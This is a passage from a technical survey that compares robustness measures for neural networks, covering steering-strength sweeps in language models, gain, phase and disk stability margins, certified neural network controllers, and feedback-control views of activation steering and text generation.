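### Why the numbers are unstable

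All three numbers depend on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, 3% of directions failed to reach the threshold at layer 20 and 46% failed at layer 36, even with Khan and colleagues' largest strength of 20. Some of this difference may come from activation length, since their formula doesn't adjust for it. Turner and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL's activations are much shorter in the earliest layers, so the same α is a larger relative change there.

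The choice of tokens to steer also matters. When Herbster and colleagues steered the response tokens but not the prompt tokens, the honesty score at the same layer and strength fell from 75 to 38.

Steering strengths tuned on one task may not suit another. Subbiah and colleagues tuned vectors for 36 writing styles on short questions, then used them for emails and summaries. Second-person narration became much weaker, while tweet style became stronger. During tuning, they required an average coherence of at least 75, whereas earlier work generally used 50. A stricter limit can force a lower strength for the same vector.

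Some directions need much more strength than others. Subbiah and colleagues could reliably steer both of their models towards a formal tone or bullet points, but not towards rhyme or the format of a screenplay. Khan and colleagues found that directions close to many others in the autoencoder's dictionary tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in the clearest case and weaker correlations elsewhere. The sign of the steering strength needed can also differ between models. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by adding a vector for the role of a scientist, and in Qwen by subtracting it.

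Herbster and colleagues report that steering with a fixed strength performs much worse after small changes in layer or α. They got more stable results from methods that check whether a token's activation is already on the honest or compassionate side of a boundary, and change it only if it isn't. With these methods, α does not determine how far each activation moves, so researchers running a sweep would also have to record the actual distances.

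## Stability margins of feedback loops with linear and neural network controllers

In a feedback loop, a network's output affects its next input, so a small error can shrink or grow with each pass around the loop. A controller measures a system, called the plant, and acts on it to keep it near a target. The loop is stable if the plant returns to the target after a small disturbance. The stability margin is how much the loop's gain, phase or dynamics can change before the loop becomes unstable.

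### Gain and phase

Suppose a room is x degrees warmer than its target, and once a minute a controller cools it by k times the measured error. After each correction, the error is (1 − k) times its previous value. With k = 0.5, the error halves every minute. With k = 1.5, the controller overshoots and the error changes sign, but its size still halves. With k = 2.5, an error of 1 degree becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in size. The loop is stable for k between 0 and 2.

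The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's strength can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. At k = 0.5 the upper gain margin is 4, because a cooling unit four times as strong as expected would raise k to 2. Engineers often express a factor g in decibels as 20 log₁₀(g), so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB.

Delay can also destabilize a loop, because the controller then corrects an error that has already changed. If each temperature reading arrives a minute late, the upper limit on k falls from 2 to 1. At k = 0.5, the loop remains stable with a delay of two minutes but not three.

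Engineers describe delay in a linear loop as a phase shift. A sine wave that travels once around the loop returns with a different height and later in its cycle. At each frequency ω, a complex number L(ω) gives both changes. Its magnitude is the ratio of the returning wave's height to the original height, and its angle is the phase shift in degrees, where 360 is a full cycle. The controller subtracts the returning signal, so a wave that returns at its original height but half a cycle late sustains itself. This happens when L(ω) = −1, which is the boundary of instability. The phase margin is the largest extra phase shift the loop can tolerate before reaching that boundary.

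Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, work through the loop

L(s) = 25 / (s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10)

where s = iω gives the response to a sine wave. If the gain changes by a factor g, disturbances die out when every root of s³ + 10s² + 10s + (10 + 25g) has a negative real part. For a cubic with positive coefficients, this requires 10 × 10 to be greater than 10 + 25g, so the upper gain margin is 3.6. The phase margin is 29.1 degrees at a frequency of 1.78 radians per second, which corresponds to an extra delay of about 0.29 seconds.

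### Margins in aviation rules

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires large airliners to have "a proper margin of stability" against flutter and similar instabilities, in which air loads and the bending of the structure reinforce each other. An autopilot can cause such an instability if its sensors pick up the airframe's vibrations and its commands amplify them.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) recommends that each control loop have a gain margin of at least 6 dB and, separately, a phase margin of at least 60 degrees in either direction. These margins apply up to the aircraft's design dive speed and may then fall steadily to zero at a speed 15% higher. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that uses other criteria should justify them technically.

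### An optimal controller with almost no margin

A linear-quadratic regulator measures every state variable of the plant, such as its position and speed, and uses the feedback that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. These regulators have guaranteed stability margins for any linear plant. The loop stays stable if the gain falls to half its design value or rises without limit, or if the phase shifts by up to 60 degrees.

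Most real controllers can't measure every state variable, so they add a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing ones from noisy measurements and a model of the plant. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise, combining the optimal regulator with this filter gives the optimal controller, known as LQG. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

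Doyle's counterexample has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here u is the control, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and y is the only measurement, with noise v. The controller minimizes the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal control is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and predicted y, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

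Suppose the real actuator applies m times the commanded control, while the filter's model still has m = 1. If the controller could measure both states, the loop's eigenvalues would have a product of 1 and a sum of 2 − mf. The loop would then be stable for any m above 2/f, which is 0.2 when q = 60 and f is therefore 10.

With the filter in the loop, stability requires

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

or m < 1 + 1/(df). If σ is also 60, then d is 10 and m has to be below 1.01. An actuator 1% stronger than the model destabilizes the optimal controller. Working through the remaining stability conditions gives a lower limit of about 0.93.

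Larger values of q and σ reduce the margin further. When d and f are both 10,000, an increase of one part in a hundred million is enough to destabilize the loop. Because d and f are always greater than 4, no choice of q and σ allows an increase of more than 6.25%.

The filter predicts the plant's motion from the command, so if the actuator's effect is larger than in the model, the estimates are wrong by an amount that grows with the command, and the gain f turns those errors into new commands. The controller is optimal only for a plant with m = 1. Doyle adds that plants that are stable without control can also have vanishing margins, and concludes that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design. A neural network trained for high reward in one simulator needs the same test, because the reward doesn't depend on how the controller would perform on a slightly different plant.

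### The disk margin

Large gain and phase margins can be misleading because each covers a change in gain alone or phase alone, while real plants differ from their models in both at once. Seiler and colleagues give an example of a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and gain margins of 0.2 and 2.1. Its L(ω) still passes close to −1, so small simultaneous changes in gain and phase can make the loop unstable. They note that this was rarely a problem when engineers designed simple controllers by hand with graphs. A computer that optimizes over a large class of controllers may improve both margins while making the loop more sensitive to combined changes.

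The disk margin covers both changes together. It multiplies L by a complex factor f, whose length changes the gain and whose angle changes the phase. In the symmetric case,

f = (2 + δ) / (2 − δ)

where δ is any complex number with length below α. For α below 2, these factors fill a disk that contains 1, the value for no change. The disk margin is the largest α for which every factor in the disk leaves the loop stable. Skewed versions allow for plants whose gain is more likely to rise than to fall, or the reverse.

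The loop reaches the boundary of instability when fL = −1 at some frequency. Substituting the formula for f and solving for δ gives δ = 2(1 + L)/(1 − L). The disk margin is therefore the smallest value, over all frequencies, of

2|1 + L(ω)| / |1 − L(ω)|

The disk margin of Seiler and colleagues' cubic loop is 0.46. The smallest perturbation that destabilizes the loop raises the gain by 23% and delays the phase by 23 degrees. Without any phase shift, the gain would have to rise by 260% to destabilize it.

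Setting δ to α or −α gives the range of gains that the disk guarantees when the phase is unchanged. The guaranteed phase shift at unchanged gain is twice the angle whose tangent is α/2:

| Disk margin α | Gain factors guaranteed | Phase shift guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.353 | 0.70 to 1.43 | 20° |
| 0.46 | 0.63 to 1.59 | 26° |
| 2/3 | 0.5 to 2 | 37° |
| 1.155 | 0.27 to 3.7 | 60° |

A disk margin of 2/3 guarantees the 6 dB gain margin in the FAA's guidance but not the 60-degree phase margin, which would require a disk margin of 1.155. However, the disk margin also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase, which the guidance does not, since it sets the two requirements separately.

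The guidance also considers only one loop at a time. An aircraft has several loops, and changes that are harmless in each loop alone can destabilize the aircraft when they occur together. Seiler and colleagues extend the disk margin to such cases by giving each loop its own factor f and varying all the factors at once.

The margin a loop needs depends on the accuracy of the model, which usually falls with frequency. Measurements from many hard disk drives closely matched a simple design model at low frequencies but differed from it in both gain and phase at higher frequencies. A phase margin of 45 degrees might therefore be enough for a slow controller but too small for a fast one. Computing the disk margin at each frequency shows where the loop is weakest, for example near a vibration that the controller fails to damp.

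### Replacing activations with sectors

These calculations need a linear controller, whose response doubles when the input wave doubles. A neural network may respond very differently to large and small waves, so no single L(ω) describes it. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) therefore defines the disk margin using signals that vary over time.

If the network's command is c, the plant receives c + p, where p is a perturbation given by

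p = δ(c + p/2)

Solving for p shows that the plant receives (2 + δ)/(2 − δ) times the command, the same factor as before. Junnarkar and colleagues then replace the number δ with any process Δ whose output has less than α² times the energy of its input, where energy is the square of a signal added up over time. If r = c + p/2 is the input to Δ, then

∫(α²r² − p²) dt ≥ 0

This is an integral quadratic constraint. The total of the squared terms up to any time can't be negative, though their sum can be negative at any one moment. The constraint also allows perturbations that are nonlinear or change over time, so the test is stricter than the one for the original disk margin.

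The network's activation functions are nonlinear too, and a similar constraint can stand in for each of them. If a ReLU or tanh neuron receives z, its output a always lies between 0 and z. Therefore

a(z − a) ≥ 0

This is a sector constraint because the function's graph lies in the sector between the lines a = 0 and a = z. LipSDP applies the same inequality to changes in a neuron's input and output.

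A loop with one state variable and one neuron shows how the constraint proves stability:

dx/dt = −x + ba, with a = φ(x)

The plant decays towards zero on its own, and the neuron pushes it away with strength b. The rate of change of x² is 2x(−x + ba). Adding 2b times the sector expression a(x − a) gives

2x(−x + ba) + 2ba(x − a) = −2b(x − a)² − 2(1 − b)x²

When 0 ≤ b < 1, the right-hand side is negative for every nonzero x. The term added on the left is never negative, so x² must decrease. This proves stability for every activation function in the sector. The bound on b can't be improved, because the state stays constant when b = 1 and φ(x) = x.

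The same method applies to larger loops. In place of x², a solver searches for a positive quadratic function of all the plant and controller states, along with a non-negative weight for each neuron and each perturbed input. As in LipSDP, the condition is a matrix inequality and the search is a semidefinite programme. Repeating it with different values of α finds the largest disk margin this method can certify. The true margin may be larger, because the proof also has to cover every other function in the sector.

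### Training inside the certified set

Junnarkar and colleagues use this certificate during training. Each round starts with a reinforcement learning step, which changes the network to increase its reward and may invalidate the certificate. The solver then tries to certify the new network. If it fails, the method projects the network to a nearby one that the solver can certify.

The projection is difficult because the matrix inequality multiplies the network's parameters by the unknown quadratic function and by the weights, so searching over all of these at once is not a convex problem. The projection keeps the weights on the perturbation fixed, and a change of variables from the group's earlier work then makes the problem convex. Solving it gives a valid quadratic function and valid neuron weights. The last step fixes these too and finds the certified network closest to the one that reinforcement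 learning produced.

They tested the method in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible rod one metre long with a small mass on top. The controller measures only the position of the rod's tip and pushes the cart with a force of up to 20 newtons. The reward is highest when the cart and rod are at rest at the target and the force is zero. The maximum total reward over two seconds is 4,000. The certified network has two internal state variables and 16 tanh neurons.

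| Controller | Certified disk margin | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | none | about 3,000 |
| Recurrent network | none | about 3,000 |
| Recurrent network with projection | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller with projection | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

With the same guarantee, the neural controller earned one and a half times as much reward as the linear one, but a quarter less than the unconstrained networks. Each average comes from only three training runs. The experiment measured reward but not the actual margins, so it doesn't show whether the unconstrained networks were fragile or merely lacked a certificate.

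The certified margin is modest, allowing gain changes of about 3 dB and phase shifts of 20 degrees. That is half the FAA's gain figure in decibels and a third of its phase figure. Junnarkar and colleagues trained the controllers on a simulated flexible rod with four state variables but certified them on a rigid one with two, to show how an engineer could design with a simple model. The guarantee carries over to the flexible rod only if bending changes the gain and phase by less than the disk allows at every frequency. A lightly damped vibration can change them by more than that near its resonance. The certified model also leaves out the 20-newton limit on the force.

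### Size limits and later methods

For the rod, the matrix in the stability condition has only 21 rows: four for the plant and controller states, 16 for the neurons and one for the perturbation. Larger networks would need much more computation, as they do with LipSDP, and this method may have to solve semidefinite programmes after every training step. Junnarkar and colleagues left out biases so that the network's output is zero at the target. Their method works for linear plants and for nonlinear plants whose nonlinear parts satisfy integral quadratic constraints.

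The sector between 0 and z is also wider than necessary when a neuron's input stays small. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, tanh(z) lies between 0.76z and z. Zhang and Xu (2023) use such local sectors in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*. Their proof then applies only to a region around the target, and it must show that the state stays in that region.

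Zhang and Xu also allow each number in a linear plant model to lie anywhere in a known interval, which suits a car with worn tyres or an aircraft with uncertain aerodynamics. Checking every possible plant is NP-hard. Their first method checks only the extreme plants, in which each number is at one end of its interval. A plant with two states and one control has six numbers and 64 extremes, while one with four states and one control has 20 numbers and over a million extremes. They also derive three quicker conditions, which may not certify some plants that the full check would.

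*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) extends the use of matrix inequalities to controller design for another class of feedback loops with neural networks. It bounds how each activation's output changes between two inputs, and states that this makes the conditions conservative.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, return to linear plants but allow biases and networks whose neurons feed back into one another. Such a network may not have a well-defined output; for example, a ReLU neuron that receives twice its own output minus 1 could settle at either 0 or 1. Calafiore and El Ghaoui rule this out with a condition on the absolute values of the feedback weights. For a single neuron, the weight on its own output must be between −1 and 1. They train the network, try to certify that the loop is stable, and retrain if the check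 fails, rather than projecting during training to keep the loop provably stable. They do this because designing the controller and its stability proof together is not a convex problem.

For a particular unstable plant with one state variable and a hard limit on the actuator, a neural controller provably achieves a lower long-run cost than any linear controller that stays within the limit, even one with memory. A linear controller's gain must be low enough that the largest errors don't push its command past the limit. A neural controller can respond strongly to small errors and level off at the limit for large ones.

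Replacing a nonlinear plant's known equations with quadratic constraints discards information. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, keep the plant's equations and use quadratic constraints only for the unknown part of the model. They train the controller together with a second function, which includes a neural network and does the job that x² does in the one-neuron proof. PGD, the attack used on image classifiers, searches for states and disturbances that violate the stability and performance conditions, and training corrects the violations it finds. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the conditions over a whole region.

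In two simulated examples, the certified regions had up to 78 times the volume of those from a matrix-inequality method derived for comparison in the same paper. With four state variables, a factor of 78 in volume is only a factor of about 3 in each direction. The proof also leaves out a small ball around the target, with a radius of about 0.03, because the conditions hold with equality at the target and α,β-CROWN can prove only strict inequalities.

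### The running example in a loop

The running example without its constant −0.5 is φ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1). It returns 0 for negative x, x between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. Feeding its output back with a positive gain g gives the loop

x(t+1) = gφ(x(t))

Because φ(0) = 0, a state at the origin stays there. If L is a Lipschitz bound on φ, then φ(x) is never larger than L times |x|, and so

|x(t+1)| ≤ gL|x(t)|

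If gL is below 1, the state shrinks at every step and the origin is stable. This small-gain argument proves stability for every g below 1 when L is the true Lipschitz constant, which is 1, but only for g below 0.5 when L is the product of spectral norms, which is 2.

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Stability proved for | Certified upper gain margin at g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 2 | g < 0.5 | 1.25 |
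| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | g < 0.71 | 1.77 |
| LipSDP | 1 | g < 1 | 2.5 |

The limit of 1 is exact, because at g = 1 every state between 0 and 1 stays where it is. A Lipschitz bound that is twice the true constant therefore halves the certified gain margin, just as it halves a certified radius.

The small-gain argument depends only on sizes, so it still works if the loop uses a delayed value of x. For the same reason, it often fails to prove stability for loops that depend on the timing of their corrections. For example, Seiler and colleagues' cubic loop is stable although it amplifies a constant signal 2.5 times. Their formula for the disk margin avoids this problem by using a variation of the small-gain argument that starts from a loop already known to be stable and bounds only the gain around the perturbation δ.

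At g = 1.2 the origin is unstable. A state of 0.1 grows by 20% at each step, reaches 1.07 after 13 steps and 1.2 after 14, then stays there because φ(1.2) = 1. Since φ is flat above 1, any disturbance that leaves the state at 1 or more disappears in one step. The state never grows beyond 1.2, even though a small-gain test around the origin would fail at this gain.

The local Lipschitz constant around x = 1.2 is zero up to a distance of 0.2, which proves that the state returns from anywhere within that distance. On a larger interval the constant is 1, so gL is 1.2 and the argument fails. A sector centred on x = 1.2 covers more states, because it uses the average slope between a state and 1.2 instead of the steepest slope between them. For a state x between 0 and 1, the average slope is (1 − x)/(1.2 − x), which is below 1/1.2. Multiplied by g, it is below 1, so every positive state moves closer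 to 1.2 at each step. The loop settles at the origin only if a disturbance pushes the state down by at least 1.2, to zero or below.

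## How the measures compare with one another and with stability margins

Robustness measures differ in what they perturb, whether they cover the worst case, and whether their result lies above or below the true value. The last column of the table gives each measure's result for the running example at x = 3, where the true robustness radius is 2.5.

| Measure | What changes | Worst case or average | Kind of result | Scope | Units | Cost | Running example |
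|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | input | worst case | lower bound on radius | one constant for all inputs, one radius per input | input distance | one pass, once the constant is known | 0.25 (product), 0.5 (true constant) |
| Interval propagation | input | worst case | lower bound | one input | input distance | a few passes | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN) | input | worst case | lower bound | one input | input distance | one backward calculation per layer | 2.5 |
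| Complete verification with bisection | input | worst case | exact, to a chosen precision | one input | input distance | exponential at worst | 2.5 |
| Randomized smoothing | input to the vote | worst case | lower bound with 99.9% confidence | one input | input distance | about 100,000 passes | 2.5 |
| Attack sweep | input | search for the worst case | upper bound | one input, then a test set | input distance | up to thousands of passes | 2.5 (both directions), no flip found (gradient) |
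| Noise sweep | input | average | estimate | one input, then a test set | noise size | hundreds of passes | 1% of decisions flip at σ = 1.07 |
| Activation sweep | hidden activation | tested directions | estimate | median over inputs | degrees or activation distance | one partial pass per step | 5.7 degrees |
| Steering sweep | hidden activation, along one vector | average | estimate | average over prompts | multiples of the vector | many generated texts per strength | 0.35 (worst unit vector) |
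| Stability margin | gain or phase of a loop | worst case | exact for linear loops, usually a lower bound otherwise | the whole loop | factor or degrees | frequency calculation or semidefinite programme | factor of 2.5 (loop gain 0.4) |

The stability margin equals the radius only by coincidence. At a loop gain of 0.5 it would be 2.

### Where the spread comes from

The certificates range from 0.25 to 2.5 because the looser methods discard information. The product bound does not account for direction, the true Lipschitz constant does not account for the flat part of the score, and interval propagation does not account for the input that the two neurons share. CROWN retains enough of this information to reach 2.5. Smoothing also reaches 2.5, because the positive inputs happen to form its worst-case shape.

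The ranking depends on the network. When the same function is written so that one neuron feeds the other, the product bound gives 0.5 and intervals give almost 2.5. Because the example has only one input, it also does not show the main weakness of noise tests, which appears in high dimensions.

Published results are harder to compare, because some methods change the classifier as well as measuring it. Brau and colleagues separate methods that make a network more robust from methods that prove how robust it is. Adversarial training improves robustness without proving it, while formal verification proves properties of a network without changing it. Lipschitz-bounded design and smoothing both improve robustness and prove it, but smoothing's proof is probabilistic and covers only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The certified accuracies of LipNeXt and diffusion denoising on ImageNet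 therefore describe two different classifiers, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much tighter one proof is than the other.

### A changed input and a changed system

A robustness radius measures the size of a single change to a fixed network's input, whereas a stability margin measures the size of a change to the system itself and concerns how disturbances develop over time.

A stable loop can still react strongly to a small disturbance. Suppose a loop has two state variables. At each step, the first becomes half its old value plus ten times the second, and the second halves. Every disturbance eventually dies out, even if all the gains rise by any factor below 2. But a disturbance of 1 in the second variable pushes the first to 10 before dying out. If a decision depended on the first variable staying below 5, this disturbance would change the decision even though the loop is stable.

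A linear loop has the same margin everywhere. Doubling a disturbance doubles the response, so if small disturbances die out, large ones do too. A network's radius varies with the input. In the running example, it is 0.3 at x = 0.8 and 3.5 at x = 4. This variation comes from nonlinearity, so nonlinear loops have it too. At a gain of 1.2, the running example's loop recovers from some disturbances but not others.

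The largest practical difference is in what the engineer is uncertain about. A control engineer starts with a nominal model of the plant and describes how far the real plant may differ from it, for example with a disk of gain and phase factors or an interval for each parameter. Measurements on real hardware can then show whether that description is wide enough. With a trained network, the engineer has the exact weights, so the map is known apart from rounding, and the uncertainty is about the inputs. Measurements can sometimes settle this too, as with the noise of a particular camera sensor. But nobody can list in advance all the ways a user might reword a question, and an l2 ball, a convenient substitute for such a list, may leave out the changes that matter.

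### What carries over from control

Of these measures, worst-case gain carries over most directly to stability margins. In the running example, the same Lipschitz bound gave both a certified radius and a limit on the loop gain.

Neural network analysis and control theory also both bound a whole system by multiplying bounds on its parts. Multiplying layer norms ignores direction and multiplying loop gains ignores phase, so both products are too pessimistic when the parts never reach their worst cases together.

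Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so a chain of per-layer bounds cannot include it. Brau and colleagues describe attempts to fix this. One compares tokens by their negative squared distance instead of their dot product, which gives a finite constant, but the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. Another, LipsFormer, replaces every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz version. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and say that such designs are better suited to stabilizing training.

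A system can tolerate each change separately but fail when the changes are combined, which is why Junnarkar and colleagues certify a disk margin. Neural networks can have the same weakness. The earlier linear classifier has 10,000 weights of ±0.01 and a score of 0.5. Flipping its decision through a single pixel would require a change of 50, which is fifty times the range from black to white, but changing every pixel by 0.005 can flip it.

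A norm ball covers combinations of pixel changes, but not combinations of different kinds of change. Rounding and a small input perturbation can together flip a decision that neither would flip alone, so Murray's certificate subtracts an allowance for each from the same score gap. Likewise, separate rotation and noise certificates for an image don't guarantee anything about the image when it is both rotated and noisy.

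### NAIS-Net and contraction

Some researchers have built control-style guarantees into the network itself. Ciccone, Gallieri and colleagues (2018), in *NAIS-NET*, treated the layers of a classifier as the time steps of a dynamical system. Each block of their network repeats the update

x(k+1) = x(k) + hσ(Ax(k) + Bu + b)

where u is the block's input, x is its internal state, h is a step size and σ is tanh or ReLU. The matrices stay the same from step to step. Training keeps A within limits that make the update contracting, which means that two different starting states move closer together under the same input. The formal condition is that the spectral radius of the update's derivative with respect to x, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, stays below some ρ < 1 wherever the activation functions aren't saturated.

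In a contracting system, the effect of the starting state fades over time. An ordinary residual network receives the image only as its starting state, so if it contracted for long enough, its final state would contain almost no information about the image. Ciccone and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where the activations of a stable residual network all converged to zero. Their design avoids this by supplying the input u again at every step, so the state settles at a point that depends on u.

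For tanh, they prove that changing the input by w moves the state by at most

h‖B‖ × ‖w‖ / (1 − ρ)

once the effect of the starting state has died out. With one neuron, h = 1, A = −0.5, B = 1 and b = 0, the update is x + tanh(u − 0.5x). Near its resting point ρ is 0.5, so the gain is 2. For u = 1, the state goes from 0 to 0.76, 1.31 and 1.64, and approaches 2. If a final layer computes the score x − 1, the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/2. This is exact, since the score reaches zero at u = 0.5.

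The gain is finite at any depth, but it can be large. The construction only keeps the eigenvalues of A a small distance from zero, and with A = −0.01 the same neuron would have a gain of 100. The theorem also holds in "a suitable matrix norm", which may not be l2, so an l2 radius needs a further conversion factor. For example, the loop with two state variables amplified a disturbance tenfold in l2 before the disturbance faded, even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5.

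At infinite depth, the tanh block's resting point is a linear function of its input, so the block can compute something more complex only if it stops after a finite number of steps. ReLU blocks don't have this limitation, but their guarantee is weaker. In the one-neuron example with ReLU and u = 1, a state that starts below 2 rises towards 2, while a state that starts at 3 stays there. Because of this, the ReLU bound contains an extra constant that doesn't shrink with the perturbation, so it can't certify a prediction with a small margin.

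Ciccone and colleagues' image experiments compared accuracy, not certified radii. On CIFAR-100, a residual network and NAIS-Net with ten steps per block had almost the same test accuracy, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 31 percentage points for the residual network and 21 for NAIS-Net. On CIFAR-10, both networks had a gap of about 8 points. A smaller gap suggests less overfitting, but a network can generalize well and still have tiny certified radii.

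Stability can also refer to training. *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks* (Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia, 2024) studies networks that adjust their internal activities to reduce prediction errors before they update their weights. It proves that, under smoothness conditions that exclude ReLU, the activities and weights settle and stay near their resting values after small disturbances. This result doesn't bound how far the trained network's output moves when an attacker changes its input.

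### Activation steering as a feedback loop

Language models seem a more natural fit for control theory because they produce text step by step. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work that treats them as dynamical systems and connects them to external controllers that monitor and correct their output. Whether this approach gives a stability margin depends on what is treated as the plant.

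In Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, time is the depth of the network. The error e(k) is the difference at layer k between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this difference, which control engineers call proportional control. The error then evolves roughly as

e(k+1) = A(1 − K)e(k) + w

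where A is the layer's average derivative, K is the steering gain and w collects everything the average leaves out. If A is 1, K is 0.5 and w is 0.1, the error settles at 0.2 instead of zero. Nguyen and colleagues add an integral term, which accumulates past errors to remove this offset, and a derivative term, which reacts to the error's rate of change and reduces overshoot.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the version with proportional and integral terms is stable if q + Mh < 1, where M bounds the size of A, q bounds the size of A(1 − K), and h is the integral gain. With M = 1, K = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the sum is 0.6, so the proof would still hold if every layer amplified errors up to 1.67 times as strongly. This is a gain margin for the averaged error. There is no feedback for an individual prompt, because they compute the steering vectors in advance from training prompts and the vectors don't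 change with the text the model is processing. In practice, the method lowered Gemma 2 2B's rate of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for the version without the two extra terms.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use feedback while the model writes. Their controller measures how well the current activation aligns with the desired behaviour and decides at random whether to steer that token. The probability of steering rises with the current shortfall in alignment, multiplied by a gain of 1, and with a running average of recent shortfalls, multiplied by 0.2. To analyse the loop, they assume that alignment s responds linearly:

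s(t+1) = φs(t) + c + gm(t) + noise

where m is 1 for a steered token and 0 otherwise, φ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, g is the effect of steering and c is a constant. They derive a range of controller gains for which this loop is stable.

The range implies a margin in the control-theory sense. Suppose φ is 0.6 and g is 0.3. With their settings, the condition holds until g reaches 0.6, which gives an upper gain margin of 2, or 6 dB. Solving the linear model exactly gives a limit of 1.57 for g and a margin of 5.2, so the condition is stricter than necessary. Actual values of φ and g would depend on the model, the layer and the steering vector.

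Eshraghi and colleagues state that the result isn't a worst-case guarantee for real text generation. It also assumes that the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. Alignment is measured in standard deviations, so with a gain of 1, a shift of one standard deviation changes the probability by 100 percentage points. If alignment is normally distributed with its usual spread, the probability can be strictly between 0 and 1 for at most about 38% of tokens. At 0 or 1, the real loop behaves differently from the linear one: it can't diverge, because the controller can do no more than steer every token, but it could alternate between steering too much and too little.

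Feedback nevertheless did better in the experiments. When every method steered half of the tokens, the controller reduced Gemma 2 2B's toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.12 for steering tokens at random, and produced more fluent text.

*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) derives a similar range of stable gains for a diffusion language model, which fills in its answer over several refinement steps. The analysis uses a local linear model for one prompt and stops being valid once the language model fixes an answer token, because steering can no longer change that token. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the loop settles well before then. A control margin also requires a tested description of how far the real model can depart from the linear one, which neither this analysis nor that of Eshraghi and colleagues provides.

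### Text generation as a feedback loop

A language model forms a loop even without steering, because each token it generates becomes part of its next input. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) still describes ordinary token-by-token decoding as open-loop control. The model commits to each token without feedback on how the whole text will turn out, so early errors can compound.

If a language model always picks the most likely token, a perturbation of the prompt's vectors that is too small to change any of its choices leaves the text exactly the same. The robustness radius for the whole text is therefore the smallest radius over its tokens. A perturbation that does change a token can affect everything that follows, because the new token stays in the context, whereas a disturbance in a stable linear loop fades.

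The usual training method makes this harder to assess. During pretraining, models predict each token from correct preceding text rather than their own output. Amo Alonso and Pavone compare this with fitting a plant model to data collected without feedback, which can look accurate but perform poorly under the controller that will use it. A margin measured on human-written text may therefore not hold for text that has already drifted. Control engineers have developed theory for this mismatch, and Amo Alonso and Pavone consider applying it to language models an open problem.

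*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows with GPT-2 that a feedback controller can settle without producing better text. The controller adjusted the randomness of sampling according to how repetitive and surprising the text was. Wherever it started, it settled near the middle of the range that gives coherent text, but the share of coherent texts varied from 21% to 83%, while the best fixed setting gave 82%. In another test, raising the randomness whenever the model began to loop cut the share of texts with exact loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of texts were still repetitive. The paper's explanation is that the controllers changed only the randomness, while the cause of the repetition was already in the context.

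A language model can also be part of a physical loop. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies feedback to the activations of models that control robots. Its best controller steered the robot while keeping task success above the baseline, but needed separate training for each task.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) considers a slower arrangement, in which a language model chooses the settings of a conventional controller every few seconds or minutes. If the loop is stable with the ideal settings and the model's error in choosing them is bounded, the state stays within some distance of its target. That distance grows with the error bound and the time between decisions. The model's computing time adds a delay, so its choices are based on old measurements.

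This is close to a conventional robustness argument in which the language model's error is the uncertainty. A robustness radius can't bound this error, because a model can output the same wrong settings for every input within that radius. An engineer can bound it by limiting the model to settings close to known good ones.
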